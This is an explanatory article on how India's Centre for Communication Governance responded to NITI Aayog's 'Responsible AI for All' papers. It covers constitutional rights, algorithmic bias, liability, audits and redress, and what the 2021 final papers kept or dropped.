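# The Centre for Communication Governance's responses to NITI Aayog's Responsible AI for All papers

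## The 2018 strategy and CCG's constitutional objections

Between 2018 and 2022 NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, published a series of papers on artificial intelligence (AI) under the slogan "AI for All". The first set out where India should use the technology. The later ones dealt with "responsible AI", the principles and checks meant to keep AI systems safe, fair and answerable to the people they affect. The Centre for Communication Governance (CCG), a research centre at National Law University Delhi, replied to one of these papers in 2020, arguing that India should base its AI rules on the rights its Constitution already protects.

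NITI Aayog (the National Institution for Transforming India) is the government's official think tank, according to Aneja (2019) in *The Problem With India's 'AI for All' Strategy*. It advises and publishes but does not make binding rules, so its papers matter mostly for how ministries and regulators may later use them. Its work on AI began when the finance minister told it, in the 2018–19 budget speech, to set up a national programme.

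National Law University Delhi founded CCG in 2013 to involve Indian law schools more closely in information law and policy, according to the university's *Centre for Communication Governance at NLU Delhi*. The centre does research, comments on draft policies and supports litigation. It assisted in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a section of India's Information Technology Act that restricted online speech. The telecom regulator also used language from a CCG submission in its rules on differential pricing of internet access. CCG is a critic with some standing inside government. Its funders include the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology and private foundations such as MacArthur and Hewlett.

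NITI Aayog's papers appeared in this order:

- June 2018: the *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (the "2018 strategy"), a discussion paper. SFLC.in's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, a short notice from an Indian digital rights group, dates it to 4 June.
- July 2020: NITI Aayog's *Towards Responsible #AIforAll* (2020) (the "2020 draft"), a working document for an expert consultation on 21 July. NITI Aayog asked for comments by 20 August and, as SFLC.in reported, later extended the period to 28 August.
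- November 2020: a second working document, on enforcement. SFLC.in's *Our Comments on "Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIForAll"* gives a release date of 18 November and a deadline of 15 December, which NITI Aayog afterwards moved to 15 January 2021.
- February 2021: Part 1 of the final approach papers, in which NITI Aayog (2021) set out its principles.
- August 2021: Satish and Syal's *Approach Document for India* (2021), which is Part 2 and concerns putting the principles into practice.
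- November 2022: NITI Aayog's *Responsible AI #AIForAll* (2022), a discussion paper that applies the principles to facial recognition. CeRAI, a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, lists it as Part 3 of the series.

CCG's known writing on the subject starts with its comments on the 2020 draft. CCG dates them to September 2020, after the consultation closed, although the web address it gives for the file suggests an August upload. Later that year, the Department of Telecommunications asked for views on an "Indian AI Stack", a proposed set of common technical layers for AI systems, and CCG answered with Jhalak Kakkar and Nidhi Singh's *Comments to the Department of Telecom on the Discussion Paper* (the "telecom submission"). Kakkar and Singh also wrote three blog posts titled "Building an AI governance framework for India", dated 18 September, 9 October and 30 October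 2020. Their *Response to Call for Inputs*, a reply to the UN human rights office about privacy, is undated but must be later because it cites the last of these posts.

The arguments below come from the telecom submission, not from the comments to NITI Aayog. Kakkar and Singh write that they draw heavily on those comments and add analysis of the department's paper. Passages that do not concern the AI stack probably repeat points CCG had already made to NITI Aayog, but the submission does not mark which sentences are new.

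CCG seems to have published nothing on the 2018 strategy when it came out. Every known CCG criticism of the strategy dates from 2020 or later, though an earlier reply may exist, because National Law University Delhi's list of submissions is selective and starts in 2019. Another Indian research group, the Centre for Internet and Society, responded within nine days with *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper* (Abraham, Hickok and colleagues, 2018), which called the strategy a welcome step.

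### What NITI Aayog proposed in 2018

NITI Aayog wrote the 2018 strategy chiefly to speed up the use of AI, and two years later it summarised the document in those terms itself. In NITI Aayog's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* the authors chose five priority sectors:

- healthcare, to widen access to affordable treatment
- agriculture, to raise farmers' incomes and reduce waste
- education, to improve access and quality
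- smart cities and infrastructure, to serve a growing urban population
- smart mobility and transportation, to reduce congestion and make travel safer

The 2018 National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence identifies fields where AI could do the most social good and where private companies would probably not invest enough without state support. Its main example is agriculture. It also envisions India as a "garage" for AI, where developers build systems for Indian conditions and then supply them to other developing countries. The paper is descriptive by design and has no budget or funding targets.

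The proposals that later drew CCG's attention, including one for crowd management, are in the chapter on smart cities. The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence describes a system that the consulting firm Accenture built to predict crowd behaviour at Singapore's fiftieth anniversary celebrations. It reports 85% accuracy for the system but doesn't explain how anyone measured this. (Accenture also helped to produce the strategy, and NITI Aayog thanks it for a "special contribution".) The strategy mentions a similar experiment to predict stampedes at the Kumbh Mela, a Hindu pilgrimage that attracts enormous crowds.

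A second proposal, for "intelligent safety systems", went well beyond crowd safety. NITI Aayog suggested command centres whose surveillance systems could "keep checks on people's movement", along with software that gathers social media posts and predicts activities likely to disturb public peace. It cited a 27% fall in crime in the city of Surat after AI-powered safety systems were introduced there. It did not compare this with other cities or with Surat's earlier trend, so the figure is little evidence of what the systems achieved. When introducing these uses, NITI Aayog singled out the danger that hackers could reach city infrastructure, but did not mention the privacy of the people under observation.

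The strategy discusses privacy and fairness in a separate chapter near the end. NITI Aayog supported the data protection law that a government committee was then drafting and recommended further rules for individual sectors. It also acknowledged that the Supreme Court had recognised privacy as a fundamental right, but did so under the heading "Spread awareness", which deals with citizens who consent to data sharing without understanding it. For harm, it proposed a negligence test instead of strict liability, so that developers who had taken appropriate steps in designing, testing and monitoring a product would have limited liability. It also proposed barring lawsuits over speculative or future damage.

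The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence discusses fairness in a single paragraph, the one CCG criticised. According to the strategy, many developers believe that a large and varied dataset describes the world accurately and that algorithms are therefore neutral. The strategy rejects this view because existing data may contain biases that have grown stronger over time. It proposes identifying the biases in the data, assessing their impact, and finding ways to reduce them. It calls this a "reactive approach" that may serve until researchers can either make the data neutral or build systems that behave neutrally despite biased data.

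### The constitutional articles and the Puttaswamy test

Kakkar and Singh instead judge AI systems against Part III of the Indian Constitution, which contains the fundamental rights. They rely on four of its articles.

Article 14 guarantees citizens and non-citizens equality before the law and the equal protection of the laws. CCG reads the article as both forbidding unequal treatment and sometimes requiring the state to treat people differently where their situations differ, to bring about equality. Article 15 prohibits the state from discriminating on grounds of religion, race, sex, caste or place of birth. CCG illustrates both articles with criminal justice. If police or courts use software to decide whom to prosecute, detain or sentence, and that software has acquired a bias against a caste or a religion, the state discriminates by using it, even if no official intends to.

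Article 19 protects freedom of speech, expression, peaceful assembly and association. It is relevant to surveillance because people who know a system is monitoring a crowd or their posts may stay at home or keep quiet. Article 21 protects life and personal liberty, and the Supreme Court has held that the right to privacy is part of Article 21 and of Part III more generally.

The privacy ruling is *K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India*, from 2017. The Court accepted that the state may sometimes intrude on privacy and laid down what it must show when it does. In Kakkar and Singh's summary there are three requirements, and one judge added another:

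1. Legality: a law must exist that authorises the intrusion.
2. Need: the state must be pursuing a legitimate aim.
3. Proportionality: there must be a rational connection between that aim and the means the state has chosen.
4. Procedural guarantees against abuse, which Justice Sanjay Kishan Kaul required in his separate opinion.

CCG holds that any government use of AI which intrudes on privacy has to pass this test. It cites the strategy's crowd surveillance proposal as an example but does not apply each step to it. Applying the steps shows how much the strategy left open. The first step requires a law, and the strategy is a discussion paper, so a city that relied on it alone to build a command centre would fail. Preventing a stampede is plainly a legitimate aim. The proposals would fare differently on proportionality. A system that predicts stampedes has to count people and track their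 density, but it can do so without identifying them. Software that reads social media for signs of unrest has a much looser connection with safety, and it also collects political speech. The test requires guarantees as well, but NITI Aayog did not specify who could see the footage, how long a city could keep it or how a resident could object.

The third step of the test, at least as CCG reports it, is the weakest. Almost any camera has some rational connection with public safety, so a court that required only that would approve a great deal of surveillance. Much therefore depends on the first requirement and on the guarantees, which come from a single judge. CCG continued to work on the question for years, and the Global Network Initiative's *The Surveillance Law Landscape in India & the Impact of Puttaswamy* (2023) presents a report that the centre spent two years preparing on what the judgment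 has meant for Indian surveillance law.

Kakkar and Singh criticise the telecom department's policy paper, not the 2018 strategy, for failing to frame its principles around constitutional rights. They raise two narrower objections to the 2018 strategy, about its surveillance proposals and its remedy for bias.

### Why cleaner data would not be enough

NITI Aayog wanted to find the biases in datasets and reduce them. Writing for CCG, Kakkar and Singh welcome the effort but say it disregards where the bias comes from, since the data "arise from a biased, unequal and discriminatory world". They describe AI systems as socio-technical, meaning that a system's behaviour depends on the society in which people build and use it as well as on its code.

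"Disregards" is somewhat unfair. NITI Aayog had denied that algorithms are neutral, noted that biases in data build up over time, and called its own method a stopgap. Kakkar and Singh are milder in their reply to the UN, where they credit the strategy with acknowledging the problem and add that regulators must "remain cognizant" of its origin. They also accept technical fixes as part of the solution, along with rules on how developers collect data and make design choices.

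NITI Aayog and CCG disagree about more than tone. NITI Aayog criticised developers because their data may not describe the world accurately, but CCG's point holds even when the data is accurate. If a bank's records correctly show that women in a district have smaller savings than men, a lending model that learns from them without error will still offer women smaller loans, which keeps their savings small. More accurate records would not change the result, because the inequality is in the district. For the same reason, NITI Aayog's long-term hope of finding techniques that make the data neutral is harder to realise than it sounds. Someone has to decide what the figures would look like in a fair society, a question that cannot be settled with statistics.

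NITI Aayog pointed out that human officials and judges are biased too, and argued that an algorithm that considers more factors than a person can may well discriminate less. It added that AI tools should still meet much higher standards. Kakkar and Singh agree that human decisions suffer from bias, but argue that the same bias does more damage in a machine, because the system affects far more people and is not subject to the legal oversight and social controls that restrain human conduct. They add that its workings are opaque and that it may keep changing after its release as it learns from new data. Both positions are plausible, and which is right probably varies from one use to another. Neither side compared human and automated decisions in India.

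The evidence CCG does offer is mostly foreign and of mixed quality. The strongest example is Amazon's experimental recruiting tool, which learned from ten years of the company's hiring records and came to prefer men because most earlier recruits had been men. The claim that semi-autonomous cars have more accidents with dark-skinned pedestrians is weaker. Its footnote cites a news report about a driver in Utah who sued Tesla after a crash. Judging by its headline, the report has nothing to do with pedestrians or skin colour. For India, Kakkar and Singh argue from general knowledge that marginalised communities have long been missing from official data and digital services, so health or finance systems could exclude them further.

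### Six routes to discrimination

Drawing largely on a 2018 Council of Europe study, CCG lists six ways an AI system can come to discriminate: the choice of target variables and class labels, the training data, how people collect those data, the selection of features, proxies, and deliberate use. This list is more useful than the general point about an unequal world because it lets readers test NITI Aayog's remedy more exactly, by asking whether better data would prevent each kind of discrimination.

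A target variable is what a system is meant to predict, and class labels sort past cases according to it. Kakkar and Singh illustrate both with an office in the centre of a large city that wants software to pick out "good" employees. No record contains the target, "good", so the company needs signs of it and might choose objectives achieved and punctuality. CCG calls these signs the class labels, though more commonly the label is the verdict, "good" or "not good", and punctuality is a criterion for assigning it. People who live in the suburbs, who may well be poorer, travel further and arrive late more often. Address therefore predicts the verdict, and the software begins to filter out whole neighbourhoods.

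Suppose the office has 100 employees who do equally good work, 50 from nearby and 50 from distant suburbs, and it counts anyone who is rarely late as good. Forty-five of the local employees qualify (90%), and 30 of the suburban employees do (60%). When the software assesses job applicants, it has their addresses but no record of their punctuality, so it gives each local applicant a 90% chance of being good and each suburban applicant a 60% chance. If the company interviews only those above 75%, it will reject every suburban applicant, including the majority who would have come on time.

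The problem is the company's decision to use punctuality as a measure of merit, and better data would not fix it. Every entry in the records is true, the two groups are the same size, and a sample of 10,000 would only make the two percentages more certain. Managers could correct the decision by judging people on the work they finish or by asking whether a late train matters for the job at all.

The example also shows a limit of the constitutional argument. Article 15 binds the state, but the office might belong to a private firm. The grounds that CCG quotes from the article also don't include neighbourhood or income. A suburban applicant to a government office could appeal to the broader guarantee in Article 14, and would have a stronger claim if the neighbourhoods were divided by caste or religion. An applicant to a private company would have to rely on an ordinary statute.

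NITI Aayog's remedy helps most when bias enters through training data or its collection, two routes that overlap in CCG's account. If a sample leaves some people out, as when nearly all of a face-matching program's training photographs show light-skinned people, adding photographs of everyone else would fix much of the problem. Skewed collection is harder to fix. CCG gives the example of police who have always watched minority neighbourhoods more closely and have therefore recorded more crime there. Adding another ten years of police records would repeat the distortion, but information gathered independently of patrols, such as surveys of victims, could reduce it. Amazon's case is harder still, because its records accurately showed whom the company had hired, and no one can collect the results of fairer hiring that did not take place.

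Features are the attributes that a system takes into account. Developers simplify a problem by selecting a few of them, and their selection may leave out details needed for a fair decision. For example, an insurer that knows only an applicant's district cannot tell a careful driver there from a reckless one. More detailed data would help if somebody noticed the gap and paid to fill it, but collecting more data on individuals would also reduce their privacy, the other right that CCG wants to protect.

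A developer who deletes caste or religion from a dataset may leave in proxies, such as a surname, postcode or school, that reveal it almost as well, and the system can learn to use them instead. In the office example, removing the address might achieve nothing if the length of the commute stays in the file. Larger datasets make the problem worse because they contain more potential proxies. Deleting caste also makes it harder for an auditor to check whether the system treats castes differently.

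Finally, an organisation or a government may deliberately design a system to discriminate, or deploy one for that purpose. Better data would only help it find the people it wants to exclude. Article 15 already forbids the state from doing this, but such discrimination is hard to prove because a person rejected by an opaque system seldom knows which factors it used, and may not know that a machine made the decision.

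## What CCG asked for in 2020

Constitutional rights do little for people who cannot prove that a system discriminated against them. Kakkar and Singh also asked for regulation. In the telecom submission, they made four requests about how India should organise its AI rules and set out five principles, each with a mechanism for implementing it.

NITI Aayog had already accepted part of the case. In its 2020 draft, a set of slides, it derived its principles from the Constitution and concluded that existing law covers most of the harms AI can cause but needs to adapt. In *Comments on the Working Document*, written for the Centre for Internet and Society in August 2020, Mohandas, Basu and Tandon called the draft the first Indian policy document of its kind to refer to the Constitution and fundamental rights. The disagreement in 2020 was mostly about what should follow from the principles.

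### A higher standard for government

Kakkar and Singh want India to hold government uses of AI to a higher regulatory threshold, at least where they directly affect fundamental rights. They name the payment of benefits, surveillance, law enforcement and criminal sentencing. Their reason is that a government system can harm the rights of a broad cross-section of the population. (Nor can a welfare claimant take their business elsewhere.)

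CCG took the idea of grading rules by risk from Europe, where the European Commission was considering judging an application's risk by its sector and intended use. Germany's Data Ethics Commission had proposed five levels, from no regulation for the software in a vending machine to a ban on the most dangerous systems. Software that decides who is creditworthy fell in the fourth level.

CCG's main example of the danger is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Kakkar and Singh write that the software was heavily biased against certain racial groups, citing a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated black people as higher risk nearly twice as often as white people. The developer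 replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both statements can be true if the groups have different rates of rearrest, so whether COMPAS is biased depends partly on which kind of error a court thinks is worse. This probably helps CCG's argument, because a public body ought to make that choice openly, but a private company had made it.

Mohandas and colleagues went further than CCG. They asked NITI Aayog to consider a moratorium on AI where the potential for harm is high and nobody can yet predict the effects, including in policing and the courts. They wanted AI only to assist the final decision-maker where officials hold power over the people affected. They also made recommendations about contractors, about whom CCG said little. A private firm's contract to perform a public function, they said, should specify who is liable and how often auditors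 inspect the system, and should state that the firm may have to publish its source code if someone challenges the algorithm in court.

NITI Aayog had said only that the state would have to explain administrative decisions it makes with AI. CCG's position lies between the two, but Kakkar and Singh ask India to "consider" a higher threshold without defining it, so it is unclear exactly where. A central ministry could set a higher threshold for itself through its purchasing rules, but not for the uses that worry CCG most, because state governments run most of India's police and the courts are independent.

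### One framework for many regulators

By 2020 India's financial regulators had begun to write their own rules on AI. Kakkar and Singh see value in this because a banking regulator understands banking, but they expect uncertainty and fragmentation if every regulator takes its own approach. For example, a lender might have to explain each refusal to the customer, while an insurer using the same model on the same customer would not. Some regulators also lack the expertise to examine an AI system. CCG therefore asks for a detailed framework of principles covering all sectors, with technical support for the bodies that apply it.

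NITI Aayog largely agreed. It wrote in the draft that overarching principles would help to guide standards and regulations, and recommended that a research institution manage them. SFLC.in complained more sharply, in its *Comments on NITI Aayog's Working Document on Responsible #AIForAll*, that NITI Aayog had given no road map for legislation. Legislation matters here because regulators take their powers from their own statutes. A ministry could publish common principles, but it would probably need Parliament to make every regulator follow them.

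The framework would also need a definition of AI. Kakkar and Singh want one specific enough to apply and flexible enough to last, but they propose no wording. Mohandas and colleagues offer the definition from their centre's earlier research, a "dynamic learning system that can be used in decision making and actioning". A fixed scoring formula arguably falls outside this definition, although it can cut off as many welfare claimants as a system that learns.

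India eventually got principles for all sectors in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which contain seven "sutras" that apply to any technology or sector. One of them is "Innovation over Restraint", which is quite different from CCG's emphasis. The Press Information Bureau's official summary, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), lists the new institutions the guidelines recommend, including an AI Governance Group.

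### When nobody can prove a defect

CCG's third request concerns existing laws. Some changes are simple to describe, such as adding provisions for driverless cars, which the Motor Vehicles Act of 1988 would need. Changes to product liability are harder to describe. Under the Consumer Protection Act of 2019, a consumer can claim compensation for harm from a defective product, but normally has to prove that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the harm.

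Suppose a self-driving car fails to recognise a pedestrian at dusk. The manufacturer holds all the evidence, which consists of the model, its training data and the car's logs. Even the manufacturer's engineers may not be able to explain why the model missed the pedestrian. A single miss also wouldn't prove a defect, since every vision system misses some people.

Kakkar and Singh ask for a detailed study of whether the present rules can work for AI. They suggest that the study could lead to a change in the burden of proof, but they do not draft one. In one possible version, the injured person would have to show only that a self-driving car hit them in conditions it was sold to handle, and the manufacturer would have to prove that the software was not defective. This would conflict with the negligence test that NITI Aayog proposed in 2018 to limit developers' liability, but a legislature could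 combine the two by excusing a developer who proves that it tested and monitored the system properly.

CCG suggests that developers document their training data and their methods of programming and testing. Regulators would decide how long developers keep these records and who may inspect them, with protection for trade secrets.

Parliament would probably have to amend the Act to shift the burden. The change would be hardest on small firms, which rarely have a legal department or much insurance. Kakkar and Singh mention the burden on small businesses when they describe the European Commission's approach, but they don't estimate the cost of this or any other proposal.

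### The "AI garage"

In its 2020 draft, NITI Aayog repeated its 2018 ambition to make India an "AI garage" for "40% of the world". Kakkar and Singh object that a system may not work safely outside the setting its developers built it for. This problem arises both when India exports systems and when it imports them from the United States, Europe or China, and it can also arise within India. The telecom department hoped AI would help rural areas that are short of doctors, and CCG asks whether developers would train such a system on data from rural clinics or from well-equipped urban hospitals.

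A diagnostic tool's positive results can be much less reliable in one setting than in another. For example, a tool might detect 90% of the cases of a disease and wrongly flag 10% of healthy people. In a city hospital where 200 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, it would flag 180 sick people and 80 healthy ones, so about 69% of those flagged would be ill. In a village where only 20 in 1,000 have the disease, the same tool would flag 18 sick people and 98 healthy ones, so about 16% would be ill. If a village clinic relied on the tool, most of its follow-up appointments would go to healthy people.

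Mohandas and colleagues worried more about Indians at home. They warned that without a law on AI, citizens could become "guinea pigs" for new systems, and they wanted India to lead other emerging economies in writing norms instead. CCG's concern about imported systems almost certainly goes back to its comments to NITI Aayog, because Kakkar and Singh cite those comments for it in *Response to Call for Inputs for the Report*.

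CCG asks for "standards and processes" but does not say who would test a system or what criteria they would use. For imports, the health ministry could require local test results before a public hospital buys a tool. Exports are harder to test because the patients and their records are in the other country. An Indian regulator could at least make developers disclose where they tested a product. Full testing in each new market would be expensive for a small firm, and the garage plan depends on selling the same product cheaply in many countries.

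### Five principles applied to a ration list

NITI Aayog listed seven principles. Kakkar and Singh discuss five, because they merge equality with inclusivity and non-discrimination and do not develop NITI Aayog's principle of "positive human values".

One of CCG's Indian examples is the Public Distribution System, which supplies subsidised food. Telangana had begun using AI and data analytics in running it, and CCG fears that such a system could classify poor households as not poor. As a hypothetical illustration, a state food department buys software that predicts household income from electricity bills and vehicle records, and the software flags 50,000 households for removal from the ration list. It flags one farm labourer's household because the vehicle registry wrongly lists him as the owner of his employer's tractor.

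#### Safety and reliability: human oversight

CCG proposes human oversight that varies with the risk. An official should review each decision about benefits before it takes effect. A self-driving car needs a person who can intervene in real time. For some other systems, it is enough for someone to review the result when a user objects.

An official who read the labourer's file might well doubt that he owns a tractor. But at 15 minutes a file, 50,000 files would take 12,500 hours, or about a year's work for six people. A department that bought the software to save staff time will be tempted to allow a minute each, and at that speed the official will mostly approve whatever the software produces. CCG sets no minimum for the time or information a reviewer must have.

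The department could order these reviews without new legislation, but two further proposals would need Parliament to act. CCG wants people to have a right to object to decisions made solely by machine, which European law provides and India's Personal Data Protection Bill of 2019 did not. It also suggests that AI systems in particularly sensitive sectors could need registration with a central authority before sale, as medical devices do. Registration would burden small firms more than any of CCG's other proposals, because they might have no income while they waited for approval.

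#### Equality and inclusion: a checklist

For bias, Kakkar and Singh recommend adapting a checklist from Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. Its first question is whether a system treats people differently because of a protected characteristic, including through proxies. Later questions cover indirect discrimination. If the algorithm or its training data put a protected group at a disadvantage, the organisation must point to a legitimate aim.

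Suppose the food department finds that the software has wrongly proposed 4% of Dalit households for removal, and 2% of others. (Dalits are the castes that others once treated as "untouchable".) The department would reply that it wants to keep ineligible households off the list, and almost any agency could name an equally good aim. The questions CCG reproduces don't cover whether another method would do less harm, so they are about as permissive as its summary of the Puttaswamy test.

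NITI Aayog's draft already contained a self-assessment guide that told developers to compare error rates across population groups. CCG added the legal questions and, for riskier systems, a check by an external auditor or a regulator. A ministry could adopt the checklist by itself. Filling it in costs little, but getting the answers would be expensive for a small firm, which would have to learn the caste and true income of a large sample of households.

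#### Privacy and security: shared investigations

CCG asked for significant breaches of privacy or security involving AI to be investigated in the way aircraft accidents are. Under an annex to the Chicago Convention, the country where an aircraft accident happens investigates it to prevent another one, not to assign blame. The body of CCG's submission proposes that countries share the reports of AI investigations, but the executive summary proposes that organisations share them.

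If the contractor leaked the department's income file, a shared report would help other states that had bought the same software. The labourer's removal is not a breach of either kind, so on a strict reading nobody would investigate it, even if errors in the vehicle registry had removed thousands of people. The comparison with aviation is also weak because a wrongly shortened ration list is much harder to notice than a plane crash. A state could require its contractors to report incidents, but sharing reports between countries would need an international agreement. CCG does not say whether a victim could use a no-blame report in court.

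Kakkar and Singh discuss the right to correct personal data under the same principle, and that right would do more for the labourer. They cite advice that organisations should prioritise correcting data that directly affect a person. Removing the tractor from his own file could restore his rations, whereas the same correction in a training set of a million households would change almost nothing.

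#### Transparency: model cards

Model cards, which Google had proposed, are short documents that accompany a trained model and describe its intended uses and how it performed under various conditions and for different groups of people. The food department might learn from the card, before buying the software, that the developer had tested it only in cities. CCG also wants rules that require disclosure of a system's purpose, expected accuracy and limitations, and that require people to be told when they are dealing with one.

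This mechanism would probably take the least work of the five. A ministry could require a card in its tenders, and a firm that has already tested its model would need little time to write one. But a small firm that builds on another company's model would depend on that company for the test results. The card would also do little for the labourer, who needs to know about the tractor in his own file. NITI Aayog's requirement that the state explain its decisions would help him more.

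Kakkar and Singh report a disagreement within government over whether developers should publish their algorithms, but don't take a side. The telecom department favoured openness, while NITI Aayog thought it more useful to explain how a system reaches decisions. CCG accepts that complete transparency may be impossible, and suggests that users, certifiers, investigators, courts and the public each need a different level of detail.

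#### Accountability: audits and complaints

Before a system enters use, CCG wants an audit in five stages, taken from a 2020 paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues. For the ration software, the stages might go as follows:

1. Scoping: auditors assess the social impact of removing households on the basis of a prediction, and look at similar systems elsewhere.
2. Mapping: they identify everyone involved, including the contractor and the vehicle registry, and record who is responsible for what.
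3. Collecting documents: they gather the developer's data sheets and assumptions, such as the assumption that the registered owner of a tractor really owns it.
4. Testing: they try extreme and hostile inputs and rank the failures by likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection: developers or auditors plan how to reduce the risks, perhaps by dropping vehicle records altogether.

Raji and colleagues designed this as an internal audit. CCG would also use external auditors and regulators, with stricter requirements for riskier systems. It does not say which body would do the work, who would pay, what happens to a system that fails, or what penalty a developer would face. Once the system is running, the development team is to monitor it continuously and correct errors.

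Kakkar and Singh suggest two models for helping people whom an AI system has already harmed, both from a report by the Atomium institute in Europe. One is an AI ombudsperson, who would audit uses of AI that the public reports as unfair. The other is a guided complaint process, as simple as filing a request under India's Right to Information Act.

SFLC.in had used the Right to Information Act to ask about the 2020 draft. According to its *RTI Reply by NITI Aayog on Working Document on Responsible AI*, the group applied on 5 August for details of the expert consultation behind the document, and NITI Aayog replied with information about it. SFLC.in wanted only information, but a labourer who has lost his rations wants them back, so a complaint process for AI would also need the power to reverse a decision. Kakkar and Singh want redress to cover harm and costs, but they set no deadline for a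 reply and do not say whether a household would keep its benefits in the meantime.

Other groups saw the same gap in NITI Aayog's draft. SFLC.in complained that it contained no grievance mechanism, which is slightly unfair, because in the self-assessment guide NITI Aayog told developers to set one up. But it had not proposed anyone independent of the developer to hear complaints. Mohandas and colleagues wanted complaint systems that people could use without digital tools or skills, which is more specific than CCG's "widely accessible".

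The food department could open a complaints desk by issuing an order, but it would need a statute to create an ombudsperson with the power to fine a private contractor or make it hand over its model. NITI Aayog addressed enforcement in its second draft, in November 2020.

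## What the 2021 papers kept, changed or left out

NITI Aayog's *Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIforAll*, the November 2020 draft, is a set of slides like the first. Its premise is that the risks of AI differ too much between uses for one set of rules to cover them all. A self-driving car may injure someone, while a credit model may discriminate. NITI Aayog therefore wanted existing regulators to enforce the rules, with a new Council for Ethics and Technology to advise them. The council would update the principles, coordinate the regulators and help decide which uses were high-risk, but could not enforce anything itself.

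NITI Aayog thought voluntary self-regulation "may be a good starting point" for private companies, because Indian firms had invested relatively little in AI and nobody yet fully understood its risks under local conditions. It would allow compulsory rules for high-risk uses, those that could significantly harm individuals, and asked the public how to identify them.

Its most detailed proposals concerned government purchasing. An ethics committee could assess each AI system, recommend whether to approve it, and be accountable for how the system worked once it was in use. The members would include a lawyer, a social scientist and at least one representative of the user community. The committee would also have to ensure that there was an affordable way to complain and that whistleblowers were protected.

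SFLC.in objected that the original deadline gave the public less than the 30 days government policy requires. CCG is not known to have responded to this draft or to the two final papers.

### CCG's requests in the final papers

Of CCG's eight main requests, two are in the 2021 approach papers more or less as CCG wanted them, five are there in weaker form, and one, the reform of liability law, is missing.

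NITI Aayog had already grounded its principles in fundamental rights in the July 2020 draft. *Principles for Responsible AI* (2021), Part 1, lists relevant articles of the Constitution, including those on equality, discrimination, life and privacy. It also invokes "constitutional morality", a Supreme Court doctrine under which the Constitution's values protect minorities even from the majority's moral views. But the list omits Article 19, on speech and assembly, and the paper mentions the right to privacy without setting out the Puttaswamy test. Its privacy principle concerns data "used for training the system", which does little for a person whom a camera only watches. Yet the paper again cites crowd monitoring as a promising use. At the 2019 Kumbh Mela, 1,100 cameras raised an alert whenever crowd density passed a threshold.

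Common principles for every sector, which were also in the July draft, were the second of CCG's requests to survive largely intact. Part 2, *Operationalizing Principles for Responsible AI* (Satish and Syal, 2021), kept the Council for Ethics and Technology and gave it the job of preventing regulators from adopting inconsistent policies, though as an adviser it could not compel them. CCG wanted a precise definition of AI, but NITI Aayog reused its 2018 description, "a constellation of technologies" that let machines act with higher levels of intelligence. A lender could not tell from this whether the rules cover its scoring formula.

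CCG's stricter standard for government became mainly a purchasing rule. In its July draft, NITI Aayog had asked only that the state explain its decisions. Satish and Syal want the government to require responsible AI practices in its procurement. This would cover much of the government's AI, since private firms had helped develop most of the systems it was using. They argue that government orders would create demand for such practices, whereas CCG based its standard on the state's power over people's rights. Otherwise, they tie strictness to risk, whoever uses the system. Where a system could violate fundamental rights, the government "should consider increased scrutiny" and make responsible practices compulsory.

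Satish and Syal also weakened the ethics committees. They dropped the seat for users, the protection for whistleblowers and the duty to secure a complaints route. In Part 2, a panel of experts may advise on a project, depending on what the system is for. An ethics committee remains in the voluntary self-assessment guide in Part 1. Satish and Syal do not explain the change, but they warn that procurement checks should not cause administrative delays.

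On liability, NITI Aayog described the problem well but proposed almost nothing. Part 1 recounts how an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The safety driver was looking at a phone, and Uber had stopped sending a second operator in the car. NITI Aayog concluded that it was difficult to say who was liable. Six months later, Satish and Syal listed liability as a subject for research and asked officials to deal with it in procurement documents. A procurement contract can settle who pays as between a ministry and its supplier, but an injured pedestrian is not a party to it. Neither paper proposes shifting the burden of proof or revives the negligence test of 2018. The July draft had included only a general finding that existing law would need to adapt.

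NITI Aayog kept the bias checks from the July draft's self-assessment guide. Under the version in Part 1, developers should set fairness goals at the start and keep monitoring the system after its release. The guide is still voluntary and lacks CCG's legal questions, so a developer who finds a gap in results between two castes cannot use it to check whether the gap is lawful.

Model cards appear in an appendix to Part 1, next to similar documents from Microsoft and IBM, but NITI Aayog does not ask anyone to publish one. Its transparency principle, which was also among the seven principles in July, calls for records that outsiders can examine "to the extent possible".

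The best case study in either paper is about human oversight. India's National Health Authority uses AI to flag suspicious claims under its public insurance scheme. A flag never stops a patient's treatment. It goes, with reasons, to a state anti-fraud unit, and the hospital is not paid until investigators have resolved their queries. The delay therefore falls on the hospital, not the patient. CCG had not settled who should bear it for welfare benefits. In choosing a vendor, the authority reserved 8% of the marks for the ability to reduce false positives and handle errors, and part of the vendor's pay depends on how many cases turn out to be real fraud. NITI Aayog did not turn this approach into a general rule. In its guide, it asks only that, where the potential harm is high, people can contest a decision and humans can step in. The July draft had a general principle of safety and reliability,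 under which CCG made its proposals for human review.

In Part 1, NITI Aayog added that the grievance mechanism it had asked for in July should be accessible to everyone and affordable, ideally free. But the 2021 papers still don't propose an ombudsperson or an independent body that could order a department to put a family back on the ration list.

None of this shows that CCG changed anyone's mind. NITI Aayog thanks the World Economic Forum, Google, Microsoft and the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, among others, but does not mention CCG in the acknowledgements of the enforcement draft or either final paper. NITI Aayog writes that Part 1 also draws on public consultations, so officials may well have read CCG's comments, but no known document credits CCG with a change. Similar wording is also poor evidence of influence. Satish and Syal write that a risk assessment must consider the "sociotechnical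 system as a whole", which resembles CCG's wording, but they cite Germany's Data Ethics Commission, whose work CCG had also used.

### The argument over flexible rules

NITI Aayog argued that regulation has historically lagged behind technology, and that the risks of AI were not yet understood well enough to write lasting rules. It noted that other countries generally kept binding law for well-understood matters, chiefly data protection. Satish and Syal added that another layer of rules might make compliance more expensive and conflict with the rules of existing regulators, such as the securities regulator's requirement that firms report the AI systems they use.

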